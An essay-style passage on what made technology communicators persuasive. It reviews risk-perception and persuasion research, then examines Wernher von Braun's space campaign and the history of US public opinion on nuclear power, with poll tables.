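# Public communicators and the perception of AI risk: what made technology visionaries persuasive, and whether AI has one

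## How can one person change what the public thinks of a technology?

A public communicator explains a technology to people outside the field and reaches a large part of the public. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun did this for spaceflight, Apple co-founder Steve Jobs for personal computers, and the biologist Rachel Carson for the dangers of pesticides. Early in 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler discussed in *AI's Perception Problems* whether artificial intelligence needs a pitchman like Jobs. The idea assumes that such figures changed public opinion, rather than becoming famous while it changed for other reasons.

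### What makes a technology feel dangerous

Engineers usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Most people judge danger by more than that. Risk perception is psychologists' term for how likely and how serious people think a danger is. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, began measuring it in the 1970s with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk and then score each one against the least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts judged it much less risky.

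The researchers also asked how many Americans each activity kills in a year. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching notes, reproduces the answers. The League members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items, but their typical estimate of its deaths was 20, the lowest for anything on the list. Their typical estimate for motor vehicles was 28,000. Technical estimates at the time were about 100 for nuclear power and about 50,000 for motor vehicles.

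This is partly because they were thinking of a disastrous year rather than an ordinary one. When asked about such a year, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

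Fear of disaster may explain the whole nuclear result, but it plays little part in most of the other activities. People were therefore also asked to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary, familiar or controllable, and whether it inspires dread. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, were not. Across the 30 items, ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill, combined with the death estimates for normal and disastrous years, predicted the scores of the League members and students almost perfectly. The experts' scores followed annual deaths, with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.62 for the League. These correlations are between group averages, and they don't show whether people fear a technology because they dread it or report dread because they already think it dangerous.

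In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) declined to blame this disagreement on public ignorance, partly because experts had been wrong before, as when they irradiated enlarged tonsils. The disagreement was still there decades later. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) described a public that worries much more about nuclear power and nuclear waste than about medical X-rays and radon, while most radiation experts lean the other way. He gave trust as one reason. A speaker who shows a table of deaths per year will not reassure people who already expect few deaths per year.

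Researchers have since applied the same method to AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate scenarios from a set of 71, among them "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario overall. This resembles the gap over nuclear power, except that many of the AI scenarios are about the future, so neither group's ratings can be checked against actual deaths.

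### Who speaks, and who passes it on

Source credibility is how much an audience trusts a speaker to know the subject and tell the truth about it. In the classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), two Yale psychologists gave students in a history course short articles on four current controversies. The text of each version was identical for everyone who read it, but some copies named a trusted source at the end and others a distrusted one. One article discussed whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Some copies attributed it to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Of the class, 94 percent called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 percent said the same of *Pravda*.

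The students answered opinion questions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one were present all three times, which gave 244 readings to analyze. Opinion moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0 percent of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6 percent when it was not. This 16.4-point gap is a messenger effect, meaning the change in opinion that comes from who delivers the same message. The effect varied widely by subject. On submarines, the net change was 36 percent when the source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was *Pravda*. On the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

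The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source but were more likely to accept the conclusion when they trusted the source. After four weeks this gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of roughly 12 and 14 percent. Hovland and Weiss called this the "sleeper effect" and attributed it to people remembering some of the argument but no longer connecting it with the person who made it.

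It is uncertain how much of this applies to a von Braun or a Carson. The readers were college students who had to read the articles. The experiment also had no neutral source, so its results don't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped the argument or *Pravda*'s name hurt it. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that people think of both together, because people would not forget the source. This exception matters more for famous people. If Hovland and Weiss were right, a famous communicator's reputation keeps helping or hurting the cause for much longer than four weeks.

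Most people do not get their opinions directly from a celebrated communicator, however. A study of the 1940 American presidential election found, surprisingly, that voters were more easily influenced by other people than by the mass media. This led to the hypothesis of a two-step flow, in which ideas travel from radio and print to "opinion leaders" and from them to less active people. An opinion leader is usually a friend, relative or colleague whom others listen to. In a study published in 1955, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld looked for opinion leaders in shopping, fashion, public affairs and moviegoing among about 700 women in Decatur, Illinois. Two years later, Katz reviewed the evidence in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* and found that it largely supported the hypothesis, but that the hypothesis needed refinement, partly because opinion leaders also got their views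 mainly from other people.

A speech can therefore reach millions of people and have little effect if listeners don't repeat it to people they know. These studies describe newspapers and radio. With online networks, a message may pass through fewer people or more before it reaches the wider public.

### Framing and amplification

Framing is choosing which aspect of a subject to put first. A speaker on AI might open with jobs, children or extinction, and each opening encourages the audience to judge AI differently.

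Even the form of a number can change what people think of a risk. Slovic and colleagues reported an experiment in which people estimated how deadly influenza is. Those who gave a death rate directly answered, on average, 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000, more than sixty times lower, though the two questions are formally the same. Seat belts are a more practical example. A fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, which makes wearing a seat belt look pointless. Over 50 years of driving, the same figures give about a 1 percent chance of death and a one-in-three chance of at least one disabling injury. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favorable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip.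 The researchers did not know whether the change would last or whether it would lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

Few people have a firm estimate of flu mortality, so the wording of the question could strongly influence their answers. But the same paper warned that settled beliefs change slowly and can survive contrary evidence. There is little reason to expect a clever opening line to undo a view of nuclear power that someone has held for 20 years.

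*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause enormous public reactions, while some serious ones cause hardly any. In its account, which borrows from communications theory, news of a danger passes through a series of "stations", including the scientist who assesses it, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and opinion leaders. Each station drops some of the information, strengthens or weakens the rest, and passes on the new version. Heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic detail and powerful symbols such as the mushroom cloud can all amplify a risk.

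Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They expected nobody to die from the radiation it released, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power. They argued that even a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people, because it suggests that those in charge do not understand the system and that worse may follow. A train wreck can kill many people and alarm few others, because everyone understands trains. They also described the opposite of amplification, which they called attenuation, and gave as examples the public's low concern about smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

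A gifted speaker is one station in this network. Kasperson and colleagues thought a prestigious source could make up for a thin message, "at least in the short run", but they didn't estimate by how much. They called their framework fledgling and left open whether it would ever predict which risks the public will take up. The framework is useful as a list of places to look for causes, but it is weaker as an explanation because it allows for both amplification and attenuation, and so can fit almost any outcome after the fact.

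### Promoters, warners and the parts of acceptance

Promoters are communicators who argue that people should welcome a technology, and warners are those who argue that it is dangerous. Their tasks differ in difficulty. Kasperson and colleagues cited a remark by the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

Slovic and colleagues offered one mechanism, the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine it. An engineer might defend burying nuclear waste in salt by going through every way it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking mainly about how many ways there are. A promoter can therefore lose support by answering objections thoroughly. The same heuristic helps people who warn of dangers, though they cannot always control the result.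 Leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, publicly raised its remote dangers and soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Warnings can also fail to cause concern, as the long indifference to radon suggests.

Promoters of different technologies also need different things from the public. Acceptance can mean willingness to use a technology, to pay for it or to live near it, and these can change independently. Someone may use a chatbot every day but refuse to pay for it and oppose the data center planned at the edge of town. Jobs needed people to buy his products. Von Braun needed taxpayers to fund rockets that almost none of them would ever fly in, and the builders of nuclear plants needed people to accept living near them. A poll that measures only general support for a technology may miss the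 kind of acceptance its future depends on.

### Five tests for a narrator

Some communicators go further than being heard. Their account of a technology becomes the one most people know and repeat, and such a person is a narrator. Five tests help to separate narrators from people who are merely prominent:

1. Is the person widely known? Polls on name recognition can answer this, and they often show that someone famous within an industry is a stranger to most voters.
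2. Do people outside the person's own camp trust them? Hovland and Weiss's result is the reason for asking. Admiration from those who already agree adds few converts.
3. Do other people repeat the account? If the two-step flow is roughly right, a message has to survive being retold by people who never heard the original.
4. Can the person show something concrete? A working machine or a poisoned river is easier to picture than a probability, and what people can picture they tend to believe possible.
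5. Did opinion or policy change afterwards, in a way that someone can trace to this person?

Only the test of traceable change measures influence. The other four tests describe conditions for influence that the research makes plausible, but a speaker could meet all four without changing public opinion.

### Why fame is poor evidence of influence

Suppose that 40 percent of the public supports a space program in January, a celebrated engineer gives a speech in March, and 50 percent supports it in June. The speech caused the whole ten-point rise only if support would otherwise have stayed at 40 percent, and usually nobody knows whether it would have. A rival country may have launched a satellite in April, or the price of the program may have come down. A government that has already decided to fund a technology will also often put its best speaker on television, in which case the decision may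 have led to both the speech and the rise in support.

Public attitudes to nuclear power in 1979 show how hard it is to isolate one persuader's influence. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened on March 16, and the accident at Three Mile Island began on March 28. A poll taken in April could not separate the film's effect from the accident's. Opposition also predated both. Slovic and colleagues noted that the industry was already struggling against hostile opinion before the accident. Events can also influence people without a persuader. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade.

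Public opinion can also affect which messages and communicators get attention. In the same paper, Slovic and colleagues described a comparison between newspaper coverage of different causes of death and people's guesses about how common each one was. The two matched closely, even after allowing for the true death rates. Newspapers could be shaping people's fears, but the researchers pointed out that editors may print what readers already care about. Similarly, a communicator may become famous because audiences seek out someone who expresses well what they have begun to think.

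Some cases have better evidence. Pollsters sometimes ask the same question before and after a speech, and archives can show that a legislator acted on a particular book. In modern experiments, researchers randomly assign speakers to audiences, so other events happening at the same time can't explain the difference between groups, but these experiments usually measure the effect of a single short exposure.

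Another bias is that people mostly remember the visionaries whose technologies worked. Suppose 20 equally gifted promoters each backed a different invention, and two of the inventions succeeded because the engineering turned out to be feasible and cheap. A generation later, the public would remember two great persuaders and credit their success to showmanship. The careers of the other 18 would be the best available check on that belief, but hardly anyone would remember them.

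## Did Wernher von Braun persuade Americans to go to the Moon?

Von Braun backed a technology that worked, so he looks good in hindsight. Many people cite his 1952 magazine series as the true beginning of the American space program, according to Reason's *Gregory Benford on Science Fiction Facing Facts*. Polls from the period support a smaller claim, that many more Americans came to think a Moon landing was possible in the years around the series. But through most of the 1960s, a majority did not think it was worth the money.

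### The plan in *Collier's*

Von Braun designed the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London in the Second World War. He surrendered to the Allies as the war ended, and by the early 1950s he was developing missiles for the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama. Willy Ley had belonged to the same German rocket society, but he left Germany after the Nazis took power and became a science writer in the United States. In 1949 Ley published *The Conquest of Space*, which was an immediate hit, with paintings by Chesley Bonestell, an artist known for his planetary landscapes. The Space Review's *Willy Ley* reports that Ley's biographer, Jared Buss, considers Ley, rather than von Braun, the most important publicist of the American space age.

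The three men came together in *Collier's*, one of the country's biggest general magazines. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. According to Gizmodo's *The Great 1952 Space Program That Almost Was*, a symposium at New York's Hayden Planetarium inspired an editor, Gordon Manning. According to Centauri Dreams' *Collier's* (2012), Ley took the idea to another editor, Cornelius Ryan. The first articles appeared on March 22, 1952, and the series ran to eight issues, the last in April 1954. *The Disney-Von Braun Collaboration and Its Influence on Space Exploration* (Wright, 1993) puts the magazine's peak circulation at about 4 million, though nobody knows how many of its readers read the space articles.

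Von Braun and his colleagues presented space travel as a sequence of construction jobs. A small satellite carrying three monkeys would go first. Then a fleet of ferry rockets, each weighing 7,000 tons, would carry up the parts of a wheel-shaped space station 250 feet across. Crews would assemble three ships near the station to take 50 people to the Moon for six weeks. Ten more ships, with 70 people aboard, would eventually go to Mars. Each stage supplied the equipment for the next, so the later stages began to look like logistical problems. A 1952 Time cover story put the station's cost at $4 billion, though Gizmodo reports that the same sum also covered the Moon expedition.

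The team allowed itself only technology that already existed. Von Braun reasoned that if engineers could design a workable Mars ship with the knowledge of the 1950s, the real one could only be better. He specified 51 engines for the first stage and a payload of 36 tons for each ferry, and the planners even included pencil sharpeners for the Mars crew. Bonestell painted the ferry rocket high above a cloud-flecked Earth. Fred Freeman, another artist, drew a cross-section of the station and put von Braun and Ley among his astronauts. Such detailed pictures could make a Moon landing seem more likely through the availability heuristic that Slovic and colleagues described.

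The series also appealed to fear. Its editors wanted the West to secure "space superiority" before the Soviet Union did. Von Braun told military audiences that missiles fired from the station could stop any opponent, as Astronomy (2022) recounts. He admitted to Time that he was writing to arouse popular enthusiasm and to embolden timid military planners.

The *Collier's* editors wrote that no serious scientist had challenged the claim that engineers could build the rockets and the station, and that the engineers needed only "time (about ten years), money and authority." Later that year, *Time* reported that several serious scientists disagreed. Milton Rosen, who ran the Navy's Viking research rocket, objected that the plan would burn more than 6,000 tons of fuel for every 36 tons it delivered. He expected a gigantic fiasco that would also strip the missile program of engineers. Von Braun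 answered that tested solutions existed but that military secrecy prevented him from describing them.

Readers had no way to judge that answer. The same secrecy silenced most of his critics, since the people who knew the latest missile work could not discuss it. Rosen could speak fairly freely only because Viking was not a weapon. Neither man was entirely right. Nobody built the 7,000-ton ferry, but astronauts did reach the Moon on chemical rockets, without the basic scientific discovery that Rosen thought space travel would probably require.

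### Disney puts the engineer on television

Walt Disney was planning a television series to promote Disneyland, his new theme park. He had plenty of old films for Fantasyland but almost nothing for Tomorrowland. One of his producers, Ward Kimball, had seen the *Collier's* articles and contacted von Braun. The result was "Man in Space," which ABC broadcast on March 9, 1955.

The film's jokes kept people watching, and von Braun gave them a reason to take its rocket launch seriously. Much of the film is a cartoon. In one scene, a puppy sneezes and slides backward across graph paper to demonstrate that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. In his own segment, von Braun soberly presents his design for a four-stage rocket and tells viewers that, with an organized and well-supported program, "a practical passenger rocket could be built and tested within ten years." The animators then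 show the rocket launching from a Pacific atoll before dawn, with sirens and searchlights.

Two more films followed. In "Man and the Moon," broadcast in December 1955, von Braun has a slide rule in his pocket as he describes the space station, and live actors then play a crew flying around the Moon. "Mars and Beyond" came in December 1957. Disney also made a film on atomic energy in the same style. Besides appearing on camera, von Braun checked the models for accuracy, and his colleague Ernst Stuhlinger remembered working with him at the studio into the early morning after days of meetings with missile contractors.

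Wright, a NASA historian, repeated an estimate that 42 million people, about a quarter of the American population, saw the first film. The figure deserves some caution because he took it from a 1961 book by Ley, one of the film's presenters. *Celestial Visions* (Hajramezan, 2021), a history thesis on the imaginative origins of American spaceflight, says only that millions tuned in. Either way, television probably brought von Braun a much larger audience than the magazine had.

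Von Braun made a gentler argument on television. According to Hajramezan, the Disney films mentioned no military use of space except reconnaissance. Stuhlinger admired von Braun's skill at addressing scientists, industry, politicians and the public separately: "He fought on all fronts each in its own language." But this approach meant that families watching Disney did not hear about the orbiting nuclear missiles.

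### More people believed in it than would pay for it

In 1949, Gallup asked Americans whether men in rockets would reach the Moon within 50 years. 15 percent said yes, and 70 percent said no. When Gallup asked again around the start of 1955, 38 percent said yes and 51 percent said no. Hajramezan attributes this change partly to *Collier's* and more broadly to all the books, films and magazines about space.

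The Disney films probably did not contribute to the 23-point rise. *Would you go to the moon?* (Edwards-Levy, 2026), a review of nearly 80 years of polling, places the second poll about five years after the first and dates a related Gallup question to near the start of 1955. "Man in Space" did not air until that March. The timing fits the *Collier's* series, but it also fits other influences. Around 1950, the Hayden Planetarium jokingly offered reservations for trips to the Moon and planets and received 25,000 requests, many quite serious. *Time* traced the craze to nuclear fission and to the V-2, which had shown that a machine could climb briefly into space. No poll was taken between 1949 and the start of the *Collier's* series, so we can't tell how much of the rise came before von Braun's first article.

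By 1957, about 40 percent of Americans expected a Moon landing within roughly 25 years. That question set a shorter deadline than the one about 50 years, so belief may have kept growing after the Disney films. But in early 1955, only 9 percent said they would like to go on the first rocket to the Moon.

Believing in a Moon landing also did not make people willing to pay for one. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) collected decades of surveys to test the common belief that the Apollo Moon program was popular in its day. He found that, except at the time of the first landing, a majority consistently thought it was not worth the cost. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025) adds a Gallup poll taken after President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, and HuffPost adds Harris polls from later in the decade.

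| Date | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Kennedy's plan for a Moon landing | 33% for, 58% against | Pessimists Archive |
| Summer 1965 | The space budget | One third for a cut, 16% for an increase | Launius |
| October 1965 | Government spending to send astronauts to the Moon | More than half in favor | Launius |
| 1967 | Landing a man on the Moon | 43% for, 46% against | HuffPost |
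| 1967 | Whether the Moon and planetary program was worth $4 billion | About a third yes, 54% no | HuffPost |
| July 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% yes | Launius |
| 1970 | Whether the landing was worth its cost | 39% yes | Edwards-Levy |

Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In 1965, 57 percent told Harris pollsters they would rather put the money into removing salt from seawater.

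These surveys used different questions, and Launius warned that answers about funding are extremely sensitive to phrasing. In a 2003 poll, for example, support for a new program to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars." Launius also wrote that about 80 percent of the public had favored the existing level of space funding since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with a third wanting cuts that same year.

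That experiment helps explain how Apollo could seem popular and unpopular at once. Many people liked the idea of a Moon landing until someone reminded them of the price. Von Braun's campaign may still have made them less reluctant to pay. Testing that would require a poll on space spending from before 1952, but the surveys Launius charted begin in 1959.

### Sputnik and the plan that was already there

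Launius concluded that the government chose Apollo for "hard-edged political reasons," most of them connected with the Cold War. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and the American press warned that a country able to do this could also deliver nuclear weapons by rocket. Congress and President Eisenhower created NASA the following year. In December 1959, according to the Marist Poll, 44 percent of Americans expected the Soviets to reach the Moon first, and 35 percent expected the United States to.

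In a private meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA officials, "I'm not that interested in space." He said that only the hope of beating the Soviets could justify such enormous spending. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson quoted these remarks in Natural History to argue that Americans went to the Moon to win the Cold War, and that love of exploration had little to do with it. The remarks are strong evidence because Kennedy made the decision to go.

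The Cold War also explains Eisenhower's earlier decision to launch a satellite, which he announced in July 1955, less than five months after "Man in Space." Kimball at Disney proposed advertising the film as a contribution to that decision. Von Braun wrote back in alarm, "For God's sake don't put it that this show triggered the presidential announcement." Eisenhower's advisers had been studying satellites as a way to watch Soviet missiles. A harmless scientific satellite would also help establish a right to fly over other countries in space.

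Kimball also said that Eisenhower called Disney the morning after the broadcast to ask for a copy to show at the Pentagon. D23's *Man in Space (television)*, an entry in Disney's own encyclopedia, presents the request as fact. Wright noted that neither Pentagon historians nor Eisenhower Library archivists could find any record of the president's interest in the films.

There is still a good case for von Braun's influence, because a frightened government has to choose what to do, and he had spent years describing one course of action in detail. Howard McCurdy (1994), in *Space and the American Imagination*, argued that a deliberate campaign by Ley, Bonestell, von Braun and others made space travel seem real and led NASA to adopt their program of exploration. In his account, adventure excited the public but could not win funding, so the campaigners tied their plans to fear of the Soviets. Hajramezan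 points to NASA's long-range plan of December 1959. It included a permanent space station and a crewed flight around the Moon, both to begin between 1965 and 1967, and a landing sometime after 1970, much as *Collier's* had proposed.

Kennedy did not follow von Braun's plan to build a space station first. He wanted a Moon landing before 1970, and the first American station, Skylab, went up in 1973, four years after Apollo 11 landed. Competition with the Soviets changed both the date and the order of von Braun's stages. His campaign had made a Moon landing a familiar option for a president looking for a race to win, though that influence is hard to measure.

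*The strange contagion of a dream*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, makes a bolder version of the argument. It argues that Sputnik turned von Braun "from a dissident to a sage," and that he used his new standing to convince American leaders that they had to go far beyond matching the Soviets. This is plausible, but the article cites no documents to show whom he convinced. It also describes lobbying inside the government by an engineer whose team had rockets to offer, which he could have done without appearing on television.

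### What the audience did not know about him

Von Braun joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and in 1940 became an officer in the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps. The SS forced prisoners from the Dora camp to build the V-2 rockets he had designed in an underground factory near Nordhausen. An estimated 20,000 people died at Dora, according to Jacobin's *Disney and NASA Keep Selling Space Travel. Nobody's Buying*. The article wrongly calls von Braun the camp's technical director. He held that title at Peenemünde, the army's rocket development center.

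After the war, von Braun came to the United States under Operation Paperclip, a secret program that recruited about 1,600 German scientists. The government shielded him from scrutiny for decades, but Americans knew he had built missiles for Hitler. MousePlanet reports that when a rocket society screened "Man in Space" in 1955, some guests disliked seeing so many German rocket scientists in it. One missile expert told Time that von Braun was "the man who lost the war for Hitler," because the V-2 had wasted German resources. The Time story describes the Nordhausen factory and its weeping director but doesn't mention the prisoners who worked there.

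People instead heard that von Braun had been a dreamer trapped in a weapons program. The story had some basis, since the Gestapo jailed him for two weeks. Wright told it in 1993, explaining that von Braun had angered the Gestapo by caring more about space than about weapons, but left out the SS and the forced labor.

The audience had good reason to believe that von Braun knew rockets, and nothing in his past made his calculations wrong. They knew much less about his character, which mattered because he also asked them to take his word on things they could not check, such as the secret technical progress he claimed and the purposes the station would serve. Nobody polled Americans on whether they would have trusted him if they had known about Dora, so the effect of the concealment is unknown.

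Von Braun's reputation has suffered since then, but Edwards-Levy reports that the share of Americans who think the space program has been worth its cost rose over the decades to a record 64 percent in 2019. By then people could judge the program by what NASA had achieved, and few needed to trust von Braun.

### Von Braun and the five tests

Von Braun was almost certainly widely known, though the evidence is a *Time* cover and audience estimates rather than polls of name recognition. It is more doubtful that people outside his own camp trusted him. Many missile engineers thought he was reckless, and as late as 1958 some respected scientists were calling his proposal to send a man 150 miles up a "circus stunt." It is unclear how much the general public trusted him, and whatever trust he had depended partly on the government keeping information from them.

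Von Braun's main strength as a communicator was that others repeated his message. Publishers turned the *Collier's* articles into three books. The wheel-shaped station appeared in a Hollywood film, *Conquest of Space*, and as a plastic model kit. According to Reason's *Willy Ley*, Ley carried the same message to places an Army engineer could hardly reach, including cereal boxes and department store displays. Von Braun said that Ley deserved much of the credit for the country's "space consciousness." Several people therefore created the account that most people came to know, though von Braun became the person most associated with it.

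He could also show people something concrete. At first he had only paintings, models and the memory of the V-2. In December 1957, the Navy made the first American attempt to answer Sputnik, but its Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad. Less than two months later, von Braun's team put the first American satellite into orbit, which proved his ability in a public way that few promoters of any technology can.

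The evidence that von Braun changed public opinion or policy is mixed. He probably deserves some credit for the rise in belief between 1949 and 1955. But the polls don't show that he persuaded a majority to pay for a Moon landing, and Kennedy's own words suggest that rivalry with the Soviet Union better explains the decision to go. Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies in the 1970s also had engineering detail and striking paintings, but there was no Soviet rival to make them urgent. Von Braun's influence is clearest in individual careers. The physicist Al Jackson read *Collier's* at 12, pestered his parents for every book on spaceflight he could find, and joined NASA and the Apollo program at 25. Readers like him were too young to influence the 1961 decision but could later help carry it out.

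## Why did nuclear power's promoters not keep public trust?

Von Braun spent years looking for a government that would adopt his plan, but the promoters of nuclear power had government support from the start. A president launched their campaign, a federal agency ran it, and Walt Disney made a film in support. Most Americans who had an opinion supported them until the late 1970s, but by 1983 about two in three opposed building more nuclear plants.

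### The official campaign

*Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on December 8, opened the campaign. Eisenhower described how destructive atomic weapons had become, then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The Eisenhower Library, in a text also titled *Atoms for Peace*, calls the speech his most important nuclear initiative and traces a range of peaceful atomic programs to it.

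Lewis Strauss, a former banker, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw both atomic weapons and atomic power. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter." He also expected much longer lives and an end to great famines. Critics of nuclear power have quoted "too cheap to meter" ever since. Defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers today's reactors. The AEC's fusion program was secret at the time, so Strauss could not have mentioned it publicly.

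Thomas Wellock, a government historian, examined the dispute in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. A few days after the speech, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles," as people then called reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand." When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Strauss almost certainly meant fission, then, but Wellock concluded that he was speaking only for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body ought not to make predictions and that he would make a few anyway as a private person, but that distinction was hard for an audience to keep in mind.

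The electric companies disliked the phrase from the beginning. Fuel is only a small part of a customer's bill, so even free uranium would not have made electricity free. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth."

Disney's film "Our Friend the Atom" aired on ABC in January 1957, presented by Heinz Haber, a German-born physicist who had also appeared in "Man in Space." Haber tells the story of a fisherman who frees a genie from a bottle and learns that it means to kill him. The fisherman tricks the genie back inside and releases it only when it agrees to grant him wishes. Haber then explains a chain reaction by setting off mousetraps loaded with table tennis balls. The film presents the atom as dangerous but under scientists' control. Nobody seems to have polled viewers before and after, so its effect on them is unknown.

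### The bomb came first

Most Americans first heard of atomic energy when it destroyed Hiroshima. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer wrote that the public alternated between dread of the bomb and daydreams about peaceful atomic energy, and he argued that the daydreams made the dread easier to live with. Lanouette (1985), in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, recalls one such daydream, a prize-winning writer's forecast that cars would run for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill. In September 1945, 56 percent of Americans called atomic power the greatest invention in over 1,000 years.

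In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart, another historian, traced both moods to stories about alchemists, mad scientists and miraculous rays, many of them older than the discovery of fission. An industry review of five decades of polls, *The two faces of nuclear energy*, also found images of both promise and peril from the start, and concluded that people fit new information into them.

At first, the public's fear was mild and mostly about war. In a 1957 survey reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 20 percent thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, and 56 percent thought it could help if people used it wisely. In 1964, 45 percent expected it to benefit mankind and 28 percent expected it to be a curse.

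Nuclear power's promoters could not easily separate the reactor from the bomb because their own argument linked the two. Eisenhower offered peaceful power as an answer to the weapons, and the agency that promoted reactors also built warheads. Decades later, for *Public Opinion Factors Regarding Nuclear Power*, Benson interviewed some two dozen people from industry, government and environmental groups. One, a public relations manager for a nuclear plant, said people associate radiation with cancer and nuclear war, and it is more frightening because nobody can see, hear or smell it. Benson also found that the disasters people imagined included a reactor exploding like an atomic bomb, which a power reactor can't do.

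### Opinion before and after the accidents

The longest series of polls is on whether people favor building more nuclear plants. The figures below are from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011).

| Date | Favor | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | |
| April 5, 1979 | 52% | 42% | Eight days after the Three Mile Island accident |
| April 15, 1979 | 44% | 43% | |
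| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% | |
| April 30, 1986 | 28% | 68% | Four days after the Chernobyl explosion |
| May 19, 1986 | 19% | 78% | |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | |

The polling firm Cambridge Reports asked a similar question more often. Just before Three Mile Island, 50 percent of its respondents were in favor and 32 percent against, according to *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), a review of about 230 surveys. About two months after the accident, 39 percent were in favor and 44 percent against. Support then partly recovered. It averaged 45 percent from the accident until mid-1981, compared with 51 percent from 1975 until the accident.

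Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks the Harris poll through the same months. Supporters of nuclear power led opponents by 26 points before the accident. Their lead shrank to 1 point, grew to 19 by August, and disappeared for a time after a presidential commission reported on the accident in October. By January 1980 it was 12 points.

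Lanouette dated the first majority against new plants to the aftermath of Three Mile Island, and HuffPost dated it to Chernobyl. In the ABC series, it appears between the two accidents, in 1983 at the latest. Some of the drop in support after 1980 could come from a change of pollster, since ABC had stopped running the survey jointly with Harris. But the Cambridge survey kept the same pollster, and Lanouette reports that it also found about 60 percent opposed by the mid-1980s. Nuclear power therefore lost most of that support during a period with no major reactor accident. Chernobyl added about ten points to an already large opposition, and that increase remained four years later.

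People turned against having a plant nearby sooner than they turned against nuclear power in general. In Gallup polls, 45 percent opposed a plant in their area in 1976, 60 percent in April 1979 and 73 percent in June 1986. Harris had found 56 percent opposed to a plant in their own community in October 1978, and when another pollster repeated the question just after the Three Mile Island accident, opposition had hardly changed. Willingness to keep using nuclear electricity declined much less. Bisconti Research (2026) found that about half the public favored using it in 1983, when only 27 percent told ABC they wanted more plants.

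### How "progress" lost its hold on the news

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns presented nuclear power from 1945 to the aftermath of Chernobyl. They coded each item by the "interpretive package" it used, which is a central idea about nuclear power and the images and catchphrases that go with it.

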